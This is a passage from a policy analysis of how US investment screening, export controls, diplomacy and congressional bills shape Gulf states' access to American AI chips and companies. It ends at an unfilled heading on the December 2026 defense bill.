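The process can take at most 120 days from the start of the review, but the parties can withdraw a notice with CFIUS's approval and file again, which restarts the clock. They withdrew 61 of the 207 notices from 2025 and refiled 51. The clock also stops during government shutdowns.

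Parties that don't have to file may choose to do so for legal certainty. Once CFIUS clears a deal, it will not normally reopen it unless the parties misled it or broke an agreement. Without clearance, CFIUS can call in a covered deal at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) notes. In 2025, CFIUS found thousands of potential unfiled deals, opened inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine.

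### Conditions and prohibitions

CFIUS can clear a risky deal on conditions, which it usually writes into a mitigation agreement. If a Gulf investor buys a stake in an AI company, the agreement could limit which technical information the investor receives, keep the two companies' networks separate or require the AI company to keep certain equipment in the United States. It could also restrict communication between the company and the investor, put a government-approved director on the board or require permission before the investor buys more shares.

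These terms resemble the security promises G42 has made to keep receiving chips, but they are easier to enforce because the company receiving the investment is in the United States, and CFIUS can inspect it, impose fines and reopen the deal. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, though its member agencies made only 40 site visits that year.

CFIUS attaches conditions to fairly few of the deals it clears. It used mitigation agreements to clear 15 of the 207 cases from 2025. Pillsbury notes that the decline in such agreements fits the Trump administration's aim of speeding up investment, although funding lapses also played a part.

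Outright bans are even rarer. Presidents made nine decisions on deals filed from 2016 to 2025, none of them against a Gulf buyer. This count understates CFIUS's power, because companies often abandon a deal when they learn that CFIUS will oppose it.

### Where Gulf investors stand

CFIUS treats some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom more favorably than other foreign investors. They do not have to make mandatory filings, and CFIUS has no authority over their non-controlling stakes. The Treasury Department's *CFIUS Excepted Foreign States* lists these four countries and no Gulf state. CFIUS chose the original three because they share intelligence with the United States and their defense industries are integrated with its own, and later added New Zealand for similar reasons (Treasury Department's *How did Treasury determine the eligible foreign states under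 the regulations?*).

The US therefore treats the UAE more favorably in export controls than in investment screening. The UAE can cite its status as a Major Defense Partner, but it lacks the intelligence relationship that the four countries share with Washington.

| Country | Notices, 2023–2025 | Declarations, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 61 | 15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 10 | 6 |
| Qatar | 5 | 2 |
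| Kuwait | 3 | 3 |
| Bahrain | 3 | 0 |
| Oman | 0 | 0 |

Only investors from China and Japan filed more notices than those from the UAE over the three years. The figures include refiled notices, so there were fewer separate deals. Emirati investors used the notice, which is the long form, for 80% of their filings, compared with 58% for Japanese investors. Emirati investors may choose it because they expect CFIUS to ask for a notice anyway, especially when a state-owned fund is buying.

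### The fast track for known investors

In February 2025, President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries in his America First Investment Policy memorandum. The Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May and, according to CFIUS, began a pilot with some of the most frequent filers. An investor answers detailed questions about its owners, directors and business before it has a deal to file, so that CFIUS has less to find out later. The program does not guarantee approval or exempt anyone from review.

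The US fast-track process for foreign investment was still a pilot in September 2026, when a Treasury official said it should begin in early 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*). The participants' names are confidential.

The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes criteria for investors. An investor would need to have made at least three separate CFIUS filings in the past three years, at least one of which did not end in a demand for more, and to expect to make another within a year. It could not have received notice of a serious violation in the past five years.

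Most of the other criteria concern distance from "adversary countries", a group that includes China, Russia and Iran. An investor would be ineligible if:

- an adversary government held more than 10% of it or could appoint a director
- private investors from those countries held more than 25%
- any of its directors or senior officers were nationals of an adversary country or based there
- it knowingly used equipment from a company on the Entity List, the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies or a similar list

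The equipment rule could be the hardest for Gulf investors to meet, because Huawei is on the Entity List and supplies networks across the region. But the rule covers only the entities an investor includes in its application, and the investor can leave some affiliates out. A fund could therefore qualify even if another company with the same owner still used Huawei.

The eligibility criteria also set no limit on the investor's own holdings in China, though they do help limit Chinese ownership of the investor. A Gulf fund could own billions of dollars' worth of Chinese technology shares and still pass this first stage, but CFIUS would consider those ties when it reviewed a deal.

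The criteria do not formally restrict the program to particular countries (Cleary Trade Watch, *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). Pillsbury expects frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low risk to benefit most. Large Emirati funds are clearly frequent filers, but it is less certain whether CFIUS considers them low risk.

### What happened in the main cases

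CFIUS must keep filings confidential, including the fact that a company has filed. News of a clearance therefore normally comes from the companies, and much of the other public information about its reviews is press reporting or inference.

In November 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Biden administration had forced Prosperity7, the venture capital fund of Saudi Aramco, to sell its shares in Rain AI after a CFIUS review. Rain was a small Californian company designing AI chips, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had invested in it. CFIUS did not confirm the report. If it is accurate, the forced sale is the clearest known case of CFIUS removing a Gulf investor from an American AI company.

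G42 agreed to buy about $335 million of shares in Cerebras, an American chip company that depended on G42 for most of its revenue. The two companies filed a notice with CFIUS, then changed the deal so that G42 would receive non-voting shares. Cerebras said in its 2024 prospectus that it believed the change put the purchase outside CFIUS's authority.

On March 31, 2025, Cerebras announced that CFIUS had cleared the investment. Press reports plausibly attributed the long review to G42's past ties to China, but neither CFIUS nor Cerebras published the reasons or any conditions. Removing G42's voting rights did little to reduce its influence as a customer. CFIUS reviews investments, so it has no authority over how much of a company's output one customer buys.

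No CFIUS decision on MGX's investments in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic appears to be public. MGX may not have needed a review if its stakes carry no board seat or technical access. Those terms would be in the shareholder agreements, which are private.

In October 2025, a group that included MGX, BlackRock, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for about $40 billion. Aligned had about 5 gigawatts of capacity in operation or planned, as much as the Abu Dhabi campus. CFIUS can review the deal if MGX gains control of the company, alone or with other foreign investors, or gains lesser rights in a part of the business that counts as sensitive. The partners have not published how they divided those rights, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence MGX obtained.

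**MGX and TikTok.** In January 2026, MGX took 15% of the new company that runs TikTok's US business. Oracle and the private equity firm Silver Lake took 15% each, and TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, kept just under 20%. An MGX executive joined the board. Because the company has data on well over 100 million Americans, that board seat would normally bring MGX's stake within CFIUS's authority. But the stake is below 25%, so the government ownership test would not make a filing mandatory.

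Trump approved the sale under a separate 2024 law that required ByteDance to give up control of the business or face a ban, so his approval does not show that CFIUS cleared MGX's part. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that critics have also questioned the administration's treatment of MGX because MGX used a stablecoin from a Trump family company to invest in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

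In September 2025, Saudi Arabia's PIF, Silver Lake and Affinity Partners agreed to buy the video game company Electronic Arts for $55 billion. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, founded Affinity. PIF was to own about 93% of Electronic Arts, according to The Wall Street Journal, so the deal would give a foreign government's fund control of the company. The Financial Times reported that people involved expected Kushner's role to make regulatory approval easier, but their expectation does not show how CFIUS treated the deal.

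An indirect clue comes from a study in CFIUS's annual report on investors from countries that boycott Israel, including Saudi Arabia. The study counts $58.5 billion of Saudi deals in finance, information and services in 2025, which equals the price of Electronic Arts plus the $3.5 billion that another PIF company paid for the games business of Niantic, the maker of *Pokémon Go*.

CFIUS wrote that it had either cleared each deal in the study or examined it under its procedures for unfiled deals. The study therefore very probably includes the Electronic Arts deal, but it does not show whether CFIUS cleared the deal or examined it under those procedures. The study's stated scope is also completed deals, but the companies did not expect to complete this one until 2026.

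### Outbound investment and Gulf funds with Chinese holdings

The Treasury also restricts some American investment abroad. Since January 2025, its Outbound Investment Security Program has banned US persons from making certain investments in Chinese companies working on AI, semiconductors and quantum technology, and has required them to report others. "US persons" include American citizens, companies organized under US law and anyone in the United States.

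The Treasury issued its first penalty under the rule in July 2026, fining an American company, Amidi, $200,000, and announced it in October, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*. Amidi had not reported that a foreign company it controlled had invested $92,478 in a Chinese AI company. The case shows that US persons cannot avoid the rule by investing through a foreign subsidiary.

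On October 22, 2026, the Treasury proposed broader outbound investment rules to carry out a law that Congress passed in 2025. The proposal would keep the existing system of reports and bans (Treasury Department, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, 2026) and extend it to Russia, North Korea and other "countries of concern" (WGAU, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026). It would also add bans on AI and biotechnology investments (*Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*). Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* calls the bans "uncharacteristically broad" for an administration that has mostly been relaxed about technology controls. Comments are due by December 7, 2026, and the current rules still apply.

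Neither version of the outbound rules generally stops a Gulf fund from investing its own money in China from Abu Dhabi or Riyadh. Prosperity7 joined a 2024 funding round for Zhipu AI, a Chinese model developer, according to the Financial Times. BIS put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025. A similar investment today would still be legal under the outbound rules if no US person took part.

A Gulf fund with American staff and partners can find it difficult to keep US persons out of restricted investments. Under the current rules, an American executive at the fund may not direct an investment that would be illegal for a US person, and would have to step aside from the decision. The fund's American subsidiaries must also follow the rules. So must American managers who invest Gulf money, so a fund run jointly with an American partner may have to avoid Chinese AI altogether.

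CFIUS also gives Washington indirect influence over a Gulf fund's other investments. When it reviews the fund's next American deal, it can consider the fund's ties to third parties and whether technology might reach them. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* warns that even investment among allies can give hostile parties indirect access to strategic assets. A fund that wants a board seat at an American chip company therefore has a reason to limit its Chinese holdings, though no published rule sets how much it may keep.

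If G42 became a US company to keep its access to chips, the US outbound investment rules would apply to it directly, covering its investments in China and those of the foreign companies it controls. G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its Chinese holdings, but Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon, reportedly took over the G42 fund that had managed many of them. Lunate would remain a foreign investor even if G42 became a US company.

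## Diplomacy, defense ties and export promotion

Much of the US bargaining with the Gulf states over AI happens outside license applications and investment filings. Leaders agree on the size of a deal, and officials then spend months negotiating the details. For the UAE, talks lasted almost 14 months, from President Trump's visit in May 2025 to the export rule of July 2026. Washington also offers membership in Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains, and promotes American technology through the American AI Exports Program. Neither seems to have determined how many chips a Gulf state receives. Military cooperation has had a more visible influence, at least for the UAE.

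### From the May 2025 visit to the July 2026 rule

The UAE went to the White House first. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, met Trump there in March 2025, and the UAE announced its $1.4 trillion investment pledge within days. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, worked on the chip agreement before Trump's visit to the UAE. The New York Times later reported that Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, had also supported giving the UAE access to the chips. On May 15, the two presidents announced the campus and the framework but left most of the security terms to their officials.

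Officials moved slowly. Commerce did not approve G42's first chips under the framework until November, after pressing the UAE for firmer investment plans, and the promised working group held its first interagency meeting in March 2026.

By then, Jacob Helberg, the Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, had become the most visible American official in the talks. According to The New Arab's *What is Pax Silica and why Qatar, UAE joined the US-led alliance* (2026), he toured Qatar, the UAE and Israel in January and signed the UAE's entry into Pax Silica with Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state. In February, he defended the UAE before a House committee, where, Combs reported, he argued that worries about dealings with China also apply to most other US partners, including Canada. Helberg cannot issue export licenses, so he could help the UAE mainly by persuading Congress and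 other departments to trust it.

After the war with Iran began, Tahnoon and other Emirati officials took a new argument directly to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*. They pointed to India, which became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in 2016 and later received better trade terms. In 2018, BIS moved India into Country Group A:5, its most favored export group. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, so it could ask for the same treatment.

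Talks continued on June 24, when Secretary of State Marco Rubio met the Emirati foreign minister, Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed, in Abu Dhabi (photograph in Hawkins, *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, 2026). The next day, Al Hajeri was in Washington for a Pax Silica summit with G42, Core42 and MGX (Middle East AI News, *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*, 2026). The July rule gave special treatment to the same three companies.

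What these meetings settled about chips is not public. The UAE Embassy published an account of the summit week that describes diplomacy as "the same handful of people showing up, again and again". BIS issued the rule two weeks after the summit.

Tahnoon's direct approach probably mattered more than the working group, which in late March had agreed only to continue technical talks on export controls. But the Journal's account comes partly from unnamed people. G42's offer to let American officials monitor its chips may also have made the decision easier to defend.

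### Qatar's chip agreement

Qatar obtained its own agreement on November 23, 2026. Commerce agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for the country through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate there. The agreement sets security requirements for physical access, remote access and customer checks, and BIS will monitor compliance. Commerce does not appear to have published the full text.

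At 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, 300,000 chips would draw 600 to 900 megawatts. QAI's share alone is nearly three times what Commerce approved for either G42 or Humain in November 2025. The real difference could be larger, because Commerce set those earlier limits in GB300 equivalents but its Qatar announcement counts chips without naming a model. As chips improve, Qatar could buy much more computing power under the same limit unless the licenses are more specific.

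Commerce valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". At the $40,000 per chip assumed earlier, they would be worth only $12 billion, so Commerce may expect Qatar to buy newer, more expensive chips.

Exporters must still apply for licenses, but reviewers are now politically committed to approving them up to the limit. Approved buyers in the UAE remain better off.

Qatar took much the same route as the UAE. Trump visited and announced an economic partnership in May 2025, Qatar joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and the chips came later. The two governments also signed an agreement and a memorandum on AI, critical minerals and rare earths around the time of their Strategic Dialogue in Washington, a regular meeting of senior officials (The Peninsula, *Qatar, US sign agreement and MOU to expand cooperation in AI*, 2026). Such meetings give officials a deadline for finishing agreements.

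### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to cover the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. Semafor's *Qatar and UAE join Trump administration’s Pax Silica agreement* (2026) describes it as crucial to the administration's effort to push allies to stop working with rivals such as China. Helberg calls it a "coalition of capabilities", in which countries join because of what their industries can contribute. The Gulf states can contribute energy, investment and sites for data centers.

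Governments have signed three main documents under the initiative:

| Document | Date | Signatories | Gulf signatories | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | From December 2025 | 25 by August 2026 | Qatar, UAE | Strengthen supply chains and coordinate economic security |
| AI Opportunity Statement | June 2026 | 35 | Bahrain, Qatar, UAE | Promote AI development and wider access to AI |
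| San Francisco Declaration | November 15, 2026 | 10 | Qatar, UAE | Agree on which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and protect them |

A country joins Pax Silica by signing the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration, according to Middle East Online's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative*. Qatar signed on January 12, 2026, and the UAE followed later that week as the ninth signatory. Bahrain's ambassador to Washington signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, but Bahrain was not then a member of Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) shows that 35 countries signed the AI statement, a figure some reports give as the Pax Silica membership. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Oman do not appear to have signed either document by the end of the June summit.

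The AI statement commits its signatories to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). They also agreed to explore exporting AI technology jointly. This could suit G42, which wants to sell computing power abroad as well as at home.

The San Francisco Declaration is narrower and proposes working groups on policy frameworks, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs and resilience, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. Gulf governments that still trade heavily with China have to consider how Beijing sees the declaration.

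One intended benefit of membership is faster shipping. In June, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system of advance approval and cargo checks for members that ship AI goods through Panama, The National (2026) reported. In August, the State Department launched a program to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). A server shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi would not normally pass through Panama, so Pax Pass should do little to speed up Gulf chip imports.

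No public evidence shows that joining Pax Silica has increased a country's chip allowance. Neither the July 2026 rule nor Commerce's Qatar announcement mentions the group. Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same approval as the UAE's G42 in November 2025, before the group existed, and Saudi Arabia did not join with its neighbors in January.

Membership has not protected countries from new restrictions either. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on November 15. Four days later, BIS's new license requirement for chip exports to Singapore took effect.

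Pax Silica members do gain regular access to American officials, which may help them in ways that are hard to see from outside. During the June summit, the Emirati delegation also held separate talks with the United States, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. If other members adopted G42's planned monitoring system, as the UAE hopes, G42 would have helped write the standard by which Washington judges G42's own data centers.

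### The American AI Exports Program

The American AI Exports Program promotes complete packages of American AI technology to foreign buyers. Trump ordered it in July 2025 through Executive Order 14320, and Commerce's International Trade Administration launched it that October. According to Baker Botts, one aim is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from US adversaries. Commerce now calls it the American SI Exports Program, using the administration's term "super intelligence".

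A "full-stack" package has five layers: computing hardware, data systems, AI models, security and applications. A Gulf health ministry, for example, could buy servers, a model and a tool for reading medical scans from one group of companies instead of arranging each purchase itself. Companies propose a package as follows:

1. They form a consortium and choose a lead member, which submits the proposal. Foreign companies may take part unless they are located in China or under Chinese ownership or control, according to a summary on Mondaq. G42 or Humain could therefore join one.
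2. Officials check that the proposal is complete and assess whether it serves the national interest, according to the program's official website.
3. The Secretary of Commerce selects packages after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office, as a Baker Botts note on Mondaq explains.
4. American ambassadors and commercial officers offer the selected packages to foreign governments and companies.

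Commerce invited the first proposals in April 2026 and received 78 applications by the summer deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). That was three times its internal estimate. IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported officials' warning that Commerce and State had too few staff for the work.

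*Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that Commerce named the first 33 consortia on November 16, including one led by Salesforce. Their packages make up a general "menu", so a consortium's selection does not mean anyone has bought its package. The executive order asks consortia to name the countries or regions they want to sell to, and some may have named the Gulf. But as of early December 2026, no Gulf government or company appears to have announced a purchase under the program.

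On November 30, Commerce opened a second route for companies that want support for a single deal, which doesn't require them to offer all five layers. This route will probably suit the Gulf better, because G42 and Humain already have chip suppliers and cloud partners and may want help with only one part of a project.

Selected packages receive priority in export license reviews. Priority does not guarantee approval, and the usual departments would still review a shipment to Humain. It does not help approved buyers in the UAE, because they need no license for chips.

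**Export finance.** Commerce can refer selected packages to federal lenders. The main one is the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), which lends to foreign buyers of American goods or guarantees loans from commercial banks. EXIM launched its ExportAI initiative in May 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026). Its longer-term loans usually cover up to 85% of a contract, so if Humain bought 10,000 GB300s for $400 million, it could borrow up to $340 million. EXIM also considers how much of an export's value is American, which may complicate loans for chips made in Taiwan.

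The order also covers equity investments and insurance against political risks such as war, mainly through the US International Development Finance Corporation. Abu Dhabi's funds have little need for American loans, but they might value the insurance after the Iranian attacks. Humain has more reason to want both loans and insurance because it is seeking outside capital. No federal loan or insurance policy for a Gulf AI data center appears to have been publicly announced.

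*It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. This criticism applies especially well to the Gulf, because G42 and Humain had agreed to their largest partnerships with American companies before the Commerce Department selected any packages for the program. Government promotion could make more of a difference in poorer countries, where Chinese suppliers often offer cheaper technology and financing.

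### Defense status by country

Four Gulf states are major non-NATO allies, a legal status that brings benefits such as joint defense research and priority for surplus American weapons but does not oblige the United States to defend them. The UAE is instead a Major Defense Partner, a title that the United States created for India and has given only to those two countries.

| Country | Defense relationship | Announced AI chip access |
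|---|---|---|
| UAE | Major Defense Partner since 2024; hosts US forces at Al Dhafra | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in 2025; no license for approved buyers since July 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Major non-NATO ally and Strategic Defense Agreement, both announced in November 2025 | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain in 2025 |
| Qatar | Major non-NATO ally since 2022; hosts the largest US base in the region, Al Udeid | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 |
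| Kuwait | Major non-NATO ally since 2004; hosts US Army forces | None known |
| Bahrain | Major non-NATO ally since 2002; hosts the US Fifth Fleet | None known |
| Oman | Neither title; lets US forces use some ports and air bases | None known |

Saudi Arabia and Qatar both gained new US defense commitments in 2025. Trump announced the Saudi alliance status and defense agreement during the crown prince's visit to Washington in November. The US and Saudi governments announced their AI partnership during the same visit, and Commerce approved chip exports to Humain a day later. The timing suggests that they negotiated defense and AI together, but it does not show that one was given in exchange for the other.

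After an Israeli strike on Doha in September 2025, Trump signed an executive order under which the United States will regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or "critical infrastructure" as a threat to its own peace and security. A large data center might count as critical infrastructure. But an executive order is weaker than a treaty, and a later president could revoke it.

The July 2026 rule is the best evidence that defense ties affected an AI decision. It cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the campaign against Iran, but does not describe that role. According to the Federal Register, wider access to military and dual-use goods will help the UAE's armed forces support American interests in the region. For AI chips, the rule refers instead to the May 2025 framework, which predates the war. The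 war therefore probably affected the rule's timing and generosity more than the basic plan to sell chips to the UAE.

Military cooperation is also a poor test of whether a country can protect chips, because an ally can host American aircraft and still miss a Chinese company renting chips through a broker. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that the UAE's help with Iran did not necessarily show that it could "keep a data center secure".

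Defense ties alone have not been enough to secure large chip approvals. Bahrain and Kuwait have been major non-NATO allies for more than 20 years, yet neither has announced such an approval or has an AI project on the scale of those in Abu Dhabi or Saudi Arabia. Defense ties seem to help most when the country also has a large chip buyer and money to invest in the United States.

### The Iran war and Gulf data centers

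Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026 exposed a weakness in how cloud companies protect their services. The companies usually copy important data and software across several nearby data centers so that customers can keep working if one fails. This works well for a fire or a power cut but less well when an enemy can hit several sites in the same country. Customers can keep another copy abroad, although laws may require some bank and government data to stay in the country.

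Stargate UAE is a larger and more concentrated target. Abu Dhabi is about 250 kilometers from the Iranian coast. The nearby Al Dhafra Air Base may bring better air defenses to the area, but it gives Iran a reason to fire there.

Spreading the campus across the country, as the UAE was considering in September, would limit the damage from one attack. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, five separate 200-megawatt sites would put about $6 billion at risk at each. But each site would need its own power, cooling and defenses. Training one large model across distant sites is also harder. Running finished models is easier to divide among sites, so a dispersed campus might serve ChatGPT users well but be less useful for training ChatGPT's successor. Building underground would protect the chips better, but construction and cooling would be more expensive.

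The United States protects the Gulf states through its forces in the region, sales of air defense systems and, for Qatar, the 2025 executive order. It does not appear to have publicly promised to defend any particular data center there. The July 2026 rule gave the UAE some indirect protection by making it easier for its armed forces to buy certain American military goods.

The same rule let G42 import chips without a license only four months after the attacks. It does not require approved buyers to protect their data centers against missiles or drones, so G42 and its partners must decide how much protection to pay for.

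## What Congress can do

Congress has no vote on individual exports of AI chips. BIS could license a $400 million shipment to Humain without telling Congress beforehand. Lawmakers can change the law, control BIS's budget and question officials. In early December 2026, they were close to passing a defense bill that would give Congress a say over chip sales to China. That part of the bill is modeled on the review process for arms sales, but as introduced it did not cover sales to Gulf states.

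### Arms sales and chip licenses

The Arms Export Control Act requires the President to notify Congress of large arms sales. For a sale to a Gulf state, Congress then has 30 days to pass a joint resolution blocking it. The State Department usually consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees first, and any of them can delay the sale with an informal "hold".

The President must notify Congress of missile sales worth tens of millions of dollars, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 contains no such procedure for chips. The Commerce Department therefore did not have to submit its approval of 35,000 chips for G42 to Congress. At $40,000 each, those chips would be worth $1.4 billion.

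The 2018 Act requires BIS to give license records to the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee who asks for them, though the committee normally has to keep them confidential. This access has been less useful for overseeing G42 since July 2026, because G42's suppliers no longer need to apply for licenses.

Congress's power over arms sales is also weaker than it looks. A President can veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress has never stopped a sale by enacting one. In 2019, Trump vetoed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes. In June 2025, the Senate voted down Democratic attempts to block sales to the UAE and Qatar.

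Congress has several less direct ways to influence chip exports:

- **Budgets:** Congress can pay for more inspectors abroad or forbid BIS to spend money on a particular action.
- **Hearings and subpoenas:** A committee can question officials and company executives in public and demand documents. The minority party can ask for records but usually cannot issue a subpoena alone.
- **Nominees:** The Senate must confirm the head of BIS and the assistant secretaries. One senator can slow a nomination, although Republicans weakened this tactic in 2025 by allowing votes on groups of nominees.
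- **Arms sales:** A committee leader unhappy with a chip decision can place a hold on weapons for the same country. Holds are a custom, and an administration can ignore them.

### Whether Congress could overturn the July 2026 rule

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a new regulation by joint resolution. Supporters need only a simple majority in the Senate, because opponents cannot filibuster. The President can veto the resolution, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto.

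The Congressional Review Act (CRA) probably covers the rule that created the list of approved buyers in the UAE. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual requirements for public comment and court review, but it does not mention the CRA. In 2025, GAO reported to Congress on BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, as the CRA requires for major rules.

The administration could make two arguments against this. First, the Act excludes rules of "particular applicability", and part of the July rule names individual companies. This argument is weaker for the rest of the rule, which changes the status of a whole country. Second, the Act takes its definition of a "rule" from a law that largely does not apply to BIS's export controls. If the dispute became serious, Congress could ask GAO for an opinion. Congress has usually followed GAO's opinions.

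When a regulation reaches Congress late in a session, the Act gives the next Congress a new period to act on it. The cutoff depends on how many days each house sits, and in recent election years it has fallen between May and August. A rule from mid-July could therefore still qualify for a vote in early 2027.

A successful resolution would cancel the whole rule, including the easier trade in military goods, and would stop BIS from issuing a substantially similar one without a new law. Lawmakers who object only to G42's approval might prefer a narrower bill.

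### The five chip bills

| Bill | Main requirement | Effect on exports to the Gulf | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Chipmakers offer chips to American buyers before selling them to China | None directly | Dropped from the 2025 defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring of exported AI chips | Probably covers all Gulf buyers | In the defense bill |
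| AI Overwatch Act | Temporary ban on selling the best chips to China, and congressional review of other sales there | No review of Gulf sales; might exempt American operators from licenses | In the defense bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Explicit power for BIS to control use of chips over a network | Covers Gulf data centers with Chinese customers | Passed the House in January 2026; the defense bill has related language |
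| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on selling chipmaking machines to China | None directly | In the defense bill, in a softer form |

The **GAIN AI Act** was a bill that responded to a shortage of chips in the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia lobbied, with White House support, to remove it from the 2025 defense bill. At the December 3 hearing, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Nvidia's chief executive that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

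The AI Overwatch Act would require BIS to certify, before approving a chip sale to China, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers. It would not require this for a sale to Humain, although those chips could also have gone to American data centers.

Of the five bills, the **Chip Security Act** would probably change the most for G42. Press accounts say its requirement would cover AI chips shipped abroad, whether or not the shipment needs a license. If the final text has no exception for approved buyers, BIS would regain some of the oversight it gave up in July, when it let G42 import chips without reporting on them.

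Nvidia has started to act before Congress requires it to. On November 30, the company announced larger export control and national security programs (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*). According to Faisal, it will require newer cloud companies outside the United States that mainly rent out AI chips, called "neoclouds," to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software can track chips for US government audits. Core42 and Humain might count as neoclouds, but the term has no legal definition, and Nvidia could change its policy.

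Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the House version of the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025. The bill would extend the review process used for arms sales since 1976 to chip export licenses, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. BIS would send each proposed license to Congress, which would have 30 days to block it.

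The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) applies the review only to sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, or to companies headquartered there. A license for a Chinese company's subsidiary in Riyadh would go to Congress, but one for Humain would not. Congress would also have to enact its resolution within the 30 days. The President can take ten days, not counting Sundays, to consider it, so lawmakers would have very little time to pass it and override a veto.

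Banks introduced the Senate version with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) requires the 30-day notice, or 60 days in late summer, but sets up no special procedure for a vote. It would forbid sales to China of chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more, which would rule out the GB300 but not the older H200.

Both versions would make some exports to the Gulf easier. A "trusted" American company could ship chips without the usual license to any country outside the prohibited group, as long as it owned and controlled them there. Amazon could then supply its own data centers in Bahrain without a license for each shipment. To qualify, a company would need to:

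- meet security standards and pass yearly audits or attest that it complies
- keep at least half of its total AI computing power in the United States
- have no more than 10% of its ownership in the hands of entities based in the countries of concern

The ownership limit does not count Emirati or Saudi shareholders, so MGX's stakes in American AI companies would not disqualify them. But the exemption would not cover chips that Humain owned and rented to xAI. G42 would struggle to qualify even as a US company, because most of its computing power would presumably be in Abu Dhabi.

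BIS would also consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries. The Senate bill defines allied countries by the country groups in force on January 1, 2026, six months before the UAE joined the most favored group, so no Gulf state would qualify.

**Remote Access Security Act.** This bill would let BIS regulate chip rentals, while BIS's November 2026 rule controls the chips that go to data centers. With the new authority, BIS could perhaps regulate Chinese companies' rental of chips inside the United States, which the November rule appears not to cover.

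The **MATCH Act** concerns the machines that make chips, mainly from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match US restrictions, according to Faisal. The Gulf states are not significant buyers of these machines, but if the bill slowed Chinese chip production, Huawei would have fewer chips to offer the Gulf as an alternative to Nvidia's.

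### The defense bill in December 2026

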